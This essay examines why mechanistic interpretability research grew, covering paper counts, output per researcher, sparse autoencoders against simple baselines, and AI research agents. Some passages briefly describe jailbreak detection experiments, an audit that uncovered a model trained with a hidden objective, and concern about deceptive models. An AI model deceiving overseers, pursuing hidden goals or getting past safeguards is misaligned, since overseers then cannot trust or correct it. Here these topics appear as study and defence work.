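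These examples show that rediscovery happened, but not how much time it took. Most of the complaints are short social-media posts by people in the community whose work had been overlooked, and nobody seems to have counted the affected projects. Reinventing a simple tool may take only a few days, but relearning its weaknesses can take much longer because researchers may first publish results that depend on them.

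### Shared papers and meetings

From 2023 the two communities had more contact. Researchers from the forums submitted more work to machine-learning conferences, and BlackboxNLP invited some of them to a panel that year. Belinkov, who had criticised the forum community for overlooking earlier work, publicly asked its researchers to send papers to NLP venues. By spring 2024 he had co-authored the paper by Marks and colleagues, which extended one of the community's main methods by combining SAEs with the search for circuits.

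Meetings also became more open. David Bau, Max Tegmark and four others organised the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshops, and the field held its first workshop at a major conference, ICML, in 2024. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that speakers at such events often included established NLP researchers. A second conference workshop followed at NeurIPS 2025. Public workshops let outsiders find out who is working on a problem and what they have already tried, which private chat groups do not.

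The convergence was incomplete. Many mechanistic interpretability researchers still preferred general machine-learning conferences and their own workshops to the NLP venues where specialists were most likely to recognise that a result repeated earlier work. Nanda acknowledged this on the BlackboxNLP panel. One obstacle was the ACL's preprint policy, which discouraged some people from submitting until the association changed it.

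### A proposal for continuous review

In 2026 Lan and colleagues proposed a public platform for replications, criticisms, negative results and unfinished experiments that don't fit into papers. It is meant to supplement peer review and to keep the speed of forum discussion without losing what people learn from it. Anyone could add to a result or question it at any time, and the platform would record who had contributed what.

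Users would also debate and revise guidelines for good experiments. If researchers kept finding that a certain test exposed faulty circuits, they could propose it as a standard check and link to the evidence. Software would track the assumptions behind each claim. When someone refuted an assumption, the software would warn people following any claim that relied on it. Such a system might have helped readers of the card-shuffling papers by putting both explanations and the later correction in one place.

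Formal standards could discourage original methods in a field that is still changing quickly, so Lan and colleagues say the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that nobody should treat them as a complete test of a study's quality. Finding people to check others' experiments is a harder problem, because this work currently earns little prestige. Lan and colleagues suggest public portfolios in which researchers could show their reviews and replications to employers, much as programmers show their code.

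They admit that the platform has no active users yet. Distill's history is a reason for caution, because its volunteers burned out despite being enthusiastic and handling fairly few articles. But Distill's editors found that reviewers put far more effort into papers they thought mattered to their community. A platform where people choose what to check could benefit from that, though it would probably leave many less prominent results unchecked.

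## Whether output per researcher rose

The number of papers a field publishes in a year equals the number of people who wrote them multiplied by the average number of papers per person. This holds exactly if each paper counts as one unit of credit, split equally among its authors, so that someone with three co-authors gets a quarter of a paper:

P = A × Q

P is the number of papers, A is the number of people who published at least one, and Q is the average output per author. Between two dates, the growth of P then divides into a part that comes from A and a part that comes from Q:

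ln(P₂/P₁) = ln(A₂/A₁) + ln(Q₂/Q₁)

### Papers per author in computer science

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, applied this identity to computer science papers on arXiv. They attributed 98.9% of the growth in papers from 2022 to 2025 to an increase in the number of authors. If the number of papers had doubled, that would mean 1.985 times as many authors and less than 1% more output per author.

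The elasticity of output with respect to researchers is one divided by this share, or about 1.01. Crediting each paper entirely to its first author gives a share of 91.1% and an elasticity of 1.10. Measured in papers, computer science had roughly constant returns, even though many researchers began using language models to help them write in those years. The ICLR conference shows a similar pattern, with submissions growing 23.9-fold from 2017 to 2025 and the number of people submitting growing 25-fold.

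Over a longer period, output per author fell. Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the number of papers the average author appeared on each year rose by about half, from 1.54 to 2.36. But the average team grew from 2.64 people to 4.75, so each author's share fell from 0.58 of a paper a year to 0.50.

A stable average can also hide large changes among individuals. Li and colleagues sorted the authors of 2021 and 2025 by whether they had published in both years:

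| Authors | Number | Average output in 2021 | Average output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 |
| Published in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.342 | – |
| New since 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.328 |
| Returned after a gap | 36,574 | – | 0.493 |

People who published in both years raised their output by 41.3%, but average output per researcher fell from 0.498 to 0.493 because two thirds of authors in 2025 were new and wrote about a third as much.

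The 41.3% figure overstates how much easier research became. Researchers who stay active for four years are a selected group, and they are also further into their careers by the end. A doctoral student in 2021 could be supervising several students by 2025 and sharing credit for all their papers. The gains were also uneven. Among the 5% of first authors who had published most in 2018–2020, those still active in both 2021 and 2025 wrote about a third more first-author papers on average in 2025 than in 2021, but the median stayed at two a year.

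About three quarters of the people who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so most of the "new" authors weren't beginners. Many people contribute to only one large project in a year. Of the authors credited with less than a quarter of a paper in 2025, nine in ten had only one paper, which had at least five authors.

Li and colleagues also followed people publishing in computer science for the first time. Of those whose first paper had an established co-author, 70.7% published again within three years, compared with 51.5% of those whose co-authors were all newcomers too. The gap is large, but it measures who stays in research rather than how much they produce, and selection or better funding may explain part of it.

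### How a changing mix of people distorts the average

Average output per researcher can be misleading because it can fall when newcomers join, even if veterans write more. In a hypothetical field, ten veterans write 0.7 papers each. Thirty newcomers then join and write 0.33 each, while the veterans' output rises to 1.0 each. The average falls from 0.7 to about 0.5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
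| Papers by the ten veterans | 7 | 10 |
| Papers by the thirty newcomers | – | 9.9 |
| Total | 7 | 19.9 |
| Average per author | 0.7 | 0.50 |

Four times as many people write 2.8 times as many papers, so the average number of papers per person falls by more than a quarter. The resulting elasticity of 0.75 looks like crowding, although nobody has become less productive.

Suppose instead that a newcomer counts as a third of a researcher, because newcomers are still learning and earn a third of a veteran's pay. The field has then grown from 10 researchers to 20, output per researcher has risen from 0.7 to about 1.0, and the elasticity is 1.5. The same forty people and twenty papers can support either conclusion. The weight has to come from something other than output, such as wages, which Bloom and colleagues used, because setting it by how much newcomers publish would assume part of the answer.

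It is also unclear why the veterans wrote three extra papers. If the newcomers made those papers possible, by maintaining software or checking results, each newcomer added an average of 0.43 papers to the field, including 0.33 of their own. If the veterans would have written them anyway, each newcomer added only 0.33.

A shrinking field can also look as if its researchers are becoming more productive. If twenty of the newcomers leave the following year and everyone else carries on as before, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

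### Measuring it in interpretability

There seems to be no study of this kind for mechanistic interpretability. Li and colleagues' method would carry over, with several changes.

Anyone measuring output per researcher would first have to choose papers by their content rather than their label, using the same definition for every year. They would also need to count forum posts and articles on company websites. Otherwise, the field's first researchers would appear to have produced nothing until they started submitting to conferences, when their output would seem to jump.

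Next, they would link each author to earlier publications, as Li and colleagues did using public databases of researchers. This would distinguish a student writing a first paper from an NLP researcher with ten years of experience who had started calling their work mechanistic.

Counting only published authors also leaves out some researchers. If a hundred people work in a field and forty of them publish 20 papers between them, output is 0.5 papers per author but 0.2 per researcher. Staff lists and training program records could supply many of the missing names. Some people work on interpretability for only part of the year, so the count should be in researcher-years.

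A fair comparison would match people at the same career stage, such as second-year researchers in 2022 with second-year researchers in 2025. Veterans' output would also need to be compared with output elsewhere in computer science, because a 40% rise among interpretability veterans between 2021 and 2025 would only have matched the increase in the rest of the discipline.

Even a careful study would have little data for the early years. Khanbayov and Kurban found only 13 conference papers with the keyword in 2023. If each had five authors, that is at most 65 people, and a few prolific ones could greatly change the average output per researcher.

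The number of papers is also a poor measure of what a field has learned. The dispute over the card-shuffling networks would count as three papers, although the first two contradicted each other. Lan and colleagues argue that many findings go unused in areas such as medical AI because nobody there can certify that they are correct. A better unit would be a result that others have confirmed and that lets someone do a task better. Such results are harder to count, but researchers have tested one of the field's main methods by roughly this standard.

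### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

The test compares an interpretability method with a baseline, a simple method that does the same job, on a task that matters to people outside the field. SAEs are a good method to test because so many researchers worked on them after 2023.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect when users were asking a chat model for help with something harmful. Some requests came with a jailbreak, text designed to get past a model's safeguards. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

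The baseline was a linear probe, which uses a single direction in the activations. The score was the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

The team had expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kinds, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

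The SAEs lost information, which was part of the problem. A probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the activations themselves. The team also suggested that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that SAEs may represent accidental patterns just as clearly as real ones, in which case a short list of features offers no protection against them.

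SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could have scored well based on punctuation. The team corrected this and other differences before running the comparison, in which the probe outperformed the SAEs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar results on other data in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested SAE probes in difficult settings. SAEs sometimes outperformed standard methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. Simple methods could also find the accidental patterns that had seemed to need an SAE. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe being "initially tricked by promising results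 for SAEs" several times. Each advantage disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline. Earlier papers that reported success without such a baseline may contain the same error.

#### Steering

SAEs might still be useful for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with SAEs taken from Gemma Scope. For each concept, it tested whether a method could detect the concept in text and whether the method could make the model include the concept in an answer.

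One of the baselines takes only a line of arithmetic. Difference in means averages the activations on texts that contain the concept, averages them on texts that don't, and subtracts:

w = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

The result w is a direction. Researchers can measure how far new activations extend along it, or add a multiple of it to the activations to steer the model.

A language model gave each steered answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method gets no credit for forcing a concept into an answer that no longer makes sense.

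| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Choosing features with labelled examples instead of by their automatic labels made SAEs much better at detection but no better at steering. At detection, they still barely beat a classifier that uses word counts and no information from inside the model. A language model wrote the texts, and its word choices may have made them easier to classify by word counts. Wu and colleagues partly blamed the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader concepts.

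In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up that suspicion by labelling SAE features with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature got the label "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. With these labels, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as a prompt.

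This is a real improvement, but the scores aren't directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches between features and tags on each site, so they tested concepts that the SAEs had captured well, whereas they took LoRA's score from AxBench's own list of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on their labels than on the original ones, so the new concepts were probably easier. They doubt that steering with features will be very useful in products, and describe it as controlled damage to the model. They see more value in it as a research tool, because changing a feature and watching the output directly tests the feature's label.

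#### A network that has learned nothing

Researchers often judge an SAE by how many of its features a language model can explain. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested that measure. Its four authors trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights, which can't have learned any concepts.

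For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features and used them to judge whether the right words in a text had been marked. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores differed more in the smaller models. As a control, the researchers replaced the input to a trained model with fresh noise for every word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

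This is probably because text has a simple structure that a random network preserves. A feature that is active only on the word "serendipitous" is easy to explain even if the network does nothing with it. But in trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those from random models mostly still responded to only one or a few words.

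If the field measured its output in explained features, researchers could produce millions of them from networks that had learned nothing, and better software would make those researchers look more productive every year. Reconstruction accuracy is a similarly flawed measure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper for ICML 2026, tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data.

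### The dispute over practical value

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. Their team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research. They based this on their own experiment and on other groups' poor results in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

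Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in a May 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that neural networks are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that nobody should expect to explain them as a collection of simple mechanisms. In their view, an explanation short enough for a person to follow would have to leave out too much of a model with billions of weights. They thought years of work had produced little of practical value and cited Google DeepMind's retreat from SAEs as evidence. They preferred to start from patterns spread across many neurons and work down. Hendrycks had a stake in this alternative because he had co-written the 2023 paper that promoted it.

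Smith and colleagues make a strong case against the hope of a complete explanation, but a weaker one against partial explanations, which can be enough to catch a fault. They acknowledge that finding out whether a model is deceiving its users may not require a list of all its true features, if such a list exists. They also say it's very hard to tell a fundamental flaw in SAEs from one that someone will fix next year.

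The best reply to the comparisons with baselines is that they cover only tasks where researchers already know what they are looking for. A linear probe for harmful intent needs labelled examples of it, whereas an SAE needs no labels and so can find a feature that nobody thought to search for, as it did with the question marks. Safety researchers care about this because they may have no examples of a model's most dangerous behaviour.

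Anthropic tested this kind of search in an auditing exercise it described in March 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. The exercise is good evidence that inspection can uncover a hidden objective, but weaker evidence for SAEs in particular, because ordinary semantic search of the training data also worked well.

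Attribution graphs offer another kind of success because they can trace how a model reached its answer, while a linear probe only detects a concept. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. But no comparison like the one Smith and colleagues ran has yet established how much the graphs help people fix or monitor models.

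In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in a post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that they had moved away from the goal of reverse engineering whole models. They would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on concrete test tasks, and try simple methods before complicated ones. Under this approach, a researcher who solves a problem with a careful prompt or a linear probe has succeeded, even without finding a circuit.

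The change makes useful output easier to measure, but output from before and after it can't be compared directly. If a team spent 2023 explaining circuits and 2026 building monitors, dividing each year's output by the number of researchers won't show which year was more productive.

On the tasks that researchers have tested most carefully, simple methods usually matched or beat SAEs, and NLP researchers had used linear probes for years before the field grew. On those tasks, the additional effort mainly produced knowledge about the limits of SAEs. Shared components made this useful knowledge easier to get, since Smith and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen all used Gemma Scope. But sharing had also helped draw many groups into one approach, so its disappointing results affected them all at once. The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that practical results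 grew faster than the number of researchers, although it can't rule out the claim for things that are harder to measure, such as understanding.

### Research by AI agents

From 2026, the number of researchers is no longer a good measure of the work that goes into interpretability research. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that runs a study from hypothesis to result. A person gives it a topic and can step in at any point. One agent proposes hypotheses, drawing on a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work. Another designs and runs the experiments with a library of 32 methods. A third checks whether the results hold with other data or models, and a fourth sends weak studies back for revision.

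In one case study, the agents examined how language models distinguish facts from people's beliefs. If a model has the correct location of a football final and is told that James thinks it's somewhere else, it should be able to answer questions about both. In Pythia-1B, the system identified an attention head that matters for questions about beliefs. Disabling it cut accuracy on these questions from 86% to 34% and hardly affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Researchers had been doing this sort of experiment by hand since about 2022.

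Wang and colleagues report that their system reproduced 16 existing papers more reliably than a general coding agent or an earlier AI-scientist system, and that it proposed better hypotheses. They were evaluating their own system, and nobody else seems to have confirmed its discoveries yet. The system's library also shows a new way that shared methods can help, since software can now apply a written technique without a newcomer spending weeks learning it.

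Suppose two researchers produced two confirmed results in 2024 and six in 2026, and that AI agents did as much of the 2026 work as four extra people would have. Output per person has tripled, but output per unit of research labour, human and machine, is still one result. In the idea production function, the agents belong in N, the quantity of research labour. An analyst who counts only people will attribute the agents' contribution to ν, the term for outside changes, or mistake it for a gain from the field's own growth.

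No agreed rate exists for converting an agent's work into researcher-years. Computing cost is one option, but prices change quickly, and a hundred useless experiments cost as much to run as a hundred good ones. People also have to check what the agents produce. If checking a result takes as long as obtaining it once did, the number of papers can rise sharply while the number of confirmed results barely increases.

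## Other explanations for the growth

The number of interpretability papers could have grown because more people joined the field, even if output per researcher never changed. Between 2020 and 2025, language models came to dominate AI research, companies put more money into interpretability, the field's name became fashionable, and many more people came to worry about AI. Any of these changes could have led to more papers without making the research easier.

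### The language-model boom

When a type of model becomes popular, more people learn how to run it, developers release more versions, and more readers want to know how it works. Khanbayov and Kurban argue that demand for interpretability grew out of the boom in language models in this way. As companies and governments start using language models in medicine, law and national security, they need to know why a model gave a particular answer.

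Their keyword data allow a rough comparison. The number of conference papers with a keyword containing "language model" rose from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, or 3.94 times. Over the same two years, papers on mechanistic interpretability rose 7.69 times. Growth rates multiply, so logarithms are the natural way to divide them up:

ln 3.94 / ln 7.69 = 1.37 / 2.04 = 0.67

Keeping pace with language-model research would account for about two thirds of interpretability's growth. The remaining factor is 7.69 / 3.94, or 1.95. Any effect of causes specific to interpretability, such as better shared tools, would have to appear mainly in that factor.

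The doubling is uncertain because the interpretability count starts from only 13 papers in 2023. The remainder would be 1.27 if that count had been 20, and 2.8 if it had been 9. The doubling also depends on the assumption that the boom alone would have made interpretability papers grow at the same pace as language-model papers. If every 1% rise in language-model papers brought a 1.5% rise in interpretability papers, the boom would account for all of the growth.

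The two keywords are also matched differently. "Language model" matches any keyword that contains the phrase, including older ones such as "pre-trained language models", whereas "mechanistic interpretability" is a single recent label. Recent labels tend to grow faster because they start near zero. At ACL, the main language conference, the exact label "large language models" went from 5 papers in 2022 to 447 in 2025, and the growth of mechanistic interpretability doesn't look fast by comparison.

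*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model rather than keywords to identify which of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences were about large language models, based on their titles and abstracts. Its series starts earlier, so it can be compared with the arXiv count of interpretability papers.

| Year | Language-model papers (Xia and colleagues) | Growth on the year before | Growth in arXiv interpretability papers |
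|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,105 | – | – |
| 2021 | 1,595 | ×1.4 | ×2.0 |
| 2022 | 2,027 | ×1.3 | ×1.2 |
| 2023 | 3,854 | ×1.9 | ×1.5 |
| 2024 | 7,109 | ×1.8 | ×2.1 |
| 2020 to 2024 | | ×6.4 | ×7.6 |

On these counts, the boom matches about 92% of the growth and leaves only a factor of 1.2 unmatched. This comparison is no more exact than the first, because the two columns cover different venues, but it shows how much the answer depends on the counting rule. Both series grew faster in 2023, but the larger acceleration in interpretability came in 2024, which fits the idea that some newcomers arrived with the boom and took time to publish.

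Other topics that arose during the boom grew at similar rates. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, papers on scaling laws (how a model's performance improves with its size and training) went from 10 in 2023 to 63 in 2025. Papers on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering, went from 1 to 97. Although these examples come from a list of topics chosen for their fast growth and don't show what a typical topic did, they show that a new topic could grow about sevenfold in two years without being unusual.

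The language-model boom and increasing returns could both have contributed to the growth. The boom could explain why people entered the field, while shared tools explain what they achieved there. Image networks offer a way to separate the two effects, because activation patching and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also work on them, but the boom gave researchers no new image networks to study. If the boom was the main cause, interpretability research on image networks should have grown no faster than computer vision as a whole. If shared methods made the work easier, that research should have grown faster than computer vision, and comparable projects should have become quicker to complete.

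### Company money and demand

Companies have paid for this research from the start. Olah worked on it at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the founders had made interpretability central to the company's direction and that the company was now "doubling down". His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Anthropic was also hiring, and it was investing in interpretability start-ups.

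Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability as well, telling them that Anthropic would try to use it to win customers in industries that value explanations. In some cases, such as mortgage assessments, the law requires decisions to be explainable. A company with commercial motives like these will hire interpretability researchers whether or not each new hire makes the others more productive.

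Anthropic's team grew from 17 people in April 2024 to an estimated 40 in September 2025. Its share of the estimated total stayed at about a third (17 of 50 positions, then 40 of 122), so employment elsewhere must have grown about as fast. The two totals come from different people using different definitions, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Less is known about hiring at the other large companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists an interpretability team among OpenAI's safety teams. It also puts safety staff of all kinds at under 5% of the workforce at each of the five large companies it compares. Without figures for team size over several years, nobody can work out how many papers the hiring added.

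The clearest example of the money is Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. It raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, from investors that included Anthropic, according to *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. That is more than the $40 million Open Philanthropy expected to spend on its whole 2025 round for technical AI safety. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, which it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

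OpenAI later explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with the start-up several times in the summer of 2026, while the company's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. This demand comes from the failures of AI systems, so it can rise even when interpretability researchers discover nothing.

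Most of these sums arrived too late to explain the growth up to 2025. Pillsbury (2025), a law firm that advised Goodfire, announced the first investment on 22 April 2025. By then, four of the five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's count had closed submissions for the year, and NeurIPS would close them in less than a month. Anthropic's spending since 2021 is a much better candidate, because it paid for the work on superposition and SAEs that many later researchers followed.

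Like better models to study, more money can raise each researcher's output without any help from colleagues. A group that stayed at ten people might improve as much as a field of a hundred if it got the same extra budget per person. A fair test would compare researchers with similar budgets in large and small groups.

Company money contributes to increasing returns when a company gives away what it paid for, as Google did with Gemma Scope. The same money spent on a private tool helps only the company's own staff and customers. Goodfire developed its main platform, Ember, in partnership with customers, and a purchase by OpenAI could increase spending on interpretability but keep some of the results private. Researchers could test whether free releases help outsiders by comparing how long outsiders' projects took before and after a release like Gemma Scope. If company money helped only the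 people it paid, there should be no difference.

### Older research under a new name

Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that researchers had good reason to work on mechanistic interpretability, because students need advisers and funders need people to fund. They quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who noticed that people who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about this subject. An academic who had studied probes for ten years could therefore attract students by describing the same work as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many NLP researchers did start using the term, to signal that they were taking part in the discussion.

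Any growth that comes from renaming existing work isn't evidence of increasing returns, because renaming adds no researchers or findings.

Renaming would have to be common to explain the growth that the language-model boom does not. If mechanistic interpretability had grown only as fast as language-model research, there would have been about 51 papers in 2025 instead of 100. Renaming could explain the other 49 only if researchers would have written about half of that year's papers anyway under another name.

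The arXiv series provides a partial check on renaming because its search terms include "probing", so it counted papers on probes even before researchers renamed that work. It grew 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, compared with 7.7-fold for the conference keyword. Renaming may explain some of the gap, though the two counts also cover different papers. If the arXiv figure is the better one, the growth left after accounting for the language-model boom falls from 1.95-fold to 1.33-fold.

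A count of authors would be more direct. Someone could take the lead authors of all mechanistic interpretability papers from 2023 and 2025, look up what they had published by the end of 2022, and sort them into three groups:

- people with earlier papers on interpretability under older labels, such as probing, model analysis or explainable AI
- people with earlier papers only on other subjects
- people with no earlier papers

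Saphra and Wiegreffe already sort lead authors in a similar way in their history, by whether they entered through the mechanistic or AI alignment community or have close ties to the interpretability community at ACL. Only people with older interpretability papers can have renamed their work. If these people wrote the same share of papers in both years, renaming may have inflated the counts but not the growth rate.

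Some of these people will have changed their methods as well as their vocabulary. Readers could compare an author's older and newer papers, with titles and dates hidden, and judge how much the research differs. An NLP researcher who used to train probes and now traces attribution graphs has changed methods, which would support the case for increasing returns if shared software made the switch easy.

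A field's name can also go out of fashion. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect that if people worried about AI risk lose faith in mechanistic interpretability, some funding and many researchers could leave, while others carry on with much the same work. Keyword counts might then fall faster than the amount of research.

### Concern about risk and the founders' prestige

Many early members joined for reasons that had little to do with how productive the field was. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe people from outside NLP, and sometimes from outside machine learning, who believed that language models could threaten humanity's existence and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Amodei gives a similar reason for urgency, arguing that researchers need to look inside models because questioning a deceptive model can't reliably reveal its deception. Someone with this motive will join when the danger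 seems great enough, even if hundreds of people already work on the problem.

The arXiv counts fit this explanation well, since AI safety papers of all kinds grew slightly faster from 2021 to 2025 than interpretability papers did. If concern about risk increased work across AI safety, factors specific to interpretability may explain little of its growth. But the language-model boom would also have raised both counts, and people worried more about AI partly because the models got better. Paper counts can't separate these causes, but a survey of newcomers might if it asked when they became concerned about AI, when they joined the field and what else they had considered doing.

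Concern about risk also doesn't explain why people chose this topic over others. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite several writers in the alignment community who question the value of interpretability. One possible reason for the choice is the standing of the field's founders. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that whatever Anthropic works on often becomes the field's focus. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was interested in Goodfire, and particularly in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved there. Cammarata was the second author of *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that introduced circuits.

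This prestige doesn't seem to extend to all of academia. Amodei, who has an obvious interest in the matter, complains of "substantial cultural resistance" there and says he has heard that ICML rejected a very popular workshop on what seemed to be a pretext.

The history of SAEs could help measure the effect of prestige. In autumn 2023, Anthropic and another team published nearly the same method within weeks of each other. If prestige influences which work researchers build on, later papers should have cited and copied Anthropic's version far more often, including in details where neither team had shown that its choice was better. The comparison would have to account for Anthropic's feature browser, which gave researchers a good reason to start with its version.

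Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionaries to a language model in 2021, but most interpretability researchers took up the idea only after Anthropic published "Toy Models of Superposition". They may have needed the theory to see what the method was for, or waited until a famous laboratory took an interest. The dates fit both explanations, so someone would have to ask the researchers to find out which is right.

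Prestige and concern about risk are both compatible with increasing returns. Prestige can even help produce them, because researchers who follow the same famous team can compare their results more easily. Concern about risk, however, would have brought people into the field even without increasing returns.

### Work that is easy to start and publish

Amodei recommends interpretability to academics and independent researchers partly because much of it doesn't need huge computing resources. Small test models and free software have made it even cheaper. Cheap research appeals to people who need publications, and there is plenty of it to do. For example, 20 public models, 30 tasks and 10 methods give 6,000 combinations, and each could become a paper even if nobody needs the result.

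This is the hardest explanation to distinguish from increasing returns, because the same shared tools can produce both. A library that cuts a project from 30 weeks to 12 does so for pointless projects as well as useful ones, so the number of papers per researcher could rise in either case.

Easier publishing differs from increasing returns in how many of the results prove useful. Suppose other people eventually confirm and use 5 of the 13 papers from 2023 but only 10 of the 100 from 2025. The number of papers would have risen 7.7 times, while the number of useful ones only doubled. If the number of researchers grew as fast as the number of papers, useful output per researcher would have fallen by about three quarters. In that case, easier publishing would have raised the paper count without increasing returns in useful output.

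The history of SAEs gives this explanation some support. Researchers published many papers on training and explaining SAEs before anyone had carefully compared them with simple methods, which then usually did as well or better. However, productive fields also spend years on promising methods that disappoint. The main machine-learning conferences also kept accepting between 20% and 30% of submissions, so they didn't become generally easier to get into. But peer review doesn't settle the matter, because reviewers accepted two incompatible explanations of the same card-shuffling network.

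A better test would be for an independent team to rerun the main experiment from every 2023 paper, since there are so few, and from a random sample of 2025 papers. The team would then wait two or three years to see whether anyone outside the original groups had relied on the results. If the share of papers that replicated and were used by others held steady while the number of papers rose sevenfold, easy publication would be a poor explanation for the growth. Nobody seems to have done this for interpretability, perhaps because replications are slow and bring little credit.

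### Papers with no safety organisation behind them

Researchers checked 954 AI safety papers from the 2026 conferences for visible links to a set list of safety organisations, training programs and funders. Only 150 of the papers (16%) had one. Even if the true number were 50% higher, more than three quarters of the papers would have no such link.

Interpretability could have a higher share of linked papers than the rest of AI safety, but only up to a limit. It has made up 28% of safety papers since 2019, and at that share it would account for about 270 of the 954 in 2026. Even if all 150 linked papers were about interpretability, about 120 of those 270, or 44%, would have no link. The real figure is probably much higher, because some of the 150 must be from other areas.

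Grants and salaries from safety organisations therefore can't have paid directly for all of the recent interpretability papers, and may have paid for only a small share. In 2019 there were few safety papers, and more than half had a link to these organisations. This pattern fits a subject that started with special support and then grew beyond it, but it also fits university researchers following the language-model boom or adopting a popular name for their work.

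The other researchers may still have benefited from these organisations. A doctoral student can use TransformerLens, Gemma Scope and Nanda's list of open problems without receiving a grant or mentioning anyone in the acknowledgments. The papers without links are a good place to look for complementarity, because direct funding from the listed organisations is unlikely to explain them. Someone could count how many of these papers have experiments that depend on shared software, downloaded SAEs or an earlier paper's method. If few do, the researchers probably came to the field because of the models or the field's name.

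The training programs also no longer consistently favoured interpretability. For its winter 2025 round of about 80 fellows, MATS deliberately reduced its share of interpretability research in favour of evaluations and work on overseeing and controlling AI. The number of conference papers with the mechanistic interpretability keyword still rose from 27 to 100 that year. But by late April only NeurIPS was still open for submissions, so the 2025 count could reflect only part of any effect of the cut.

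## Why agent foundations and eliciting latent knowledge stayed smaller

The language-model boom and worry about AI risk could have helped many safety topics besides interpretability, but at least two stayed small. One is agent foundations, mathematical and conceptual research on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. An institute made it a priority in 2013, seven years before Olah and his colleagues introduced circuits. The other is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. It became a research topic in December 2021, the same month Anthropic published its first paper on transformer circuits.

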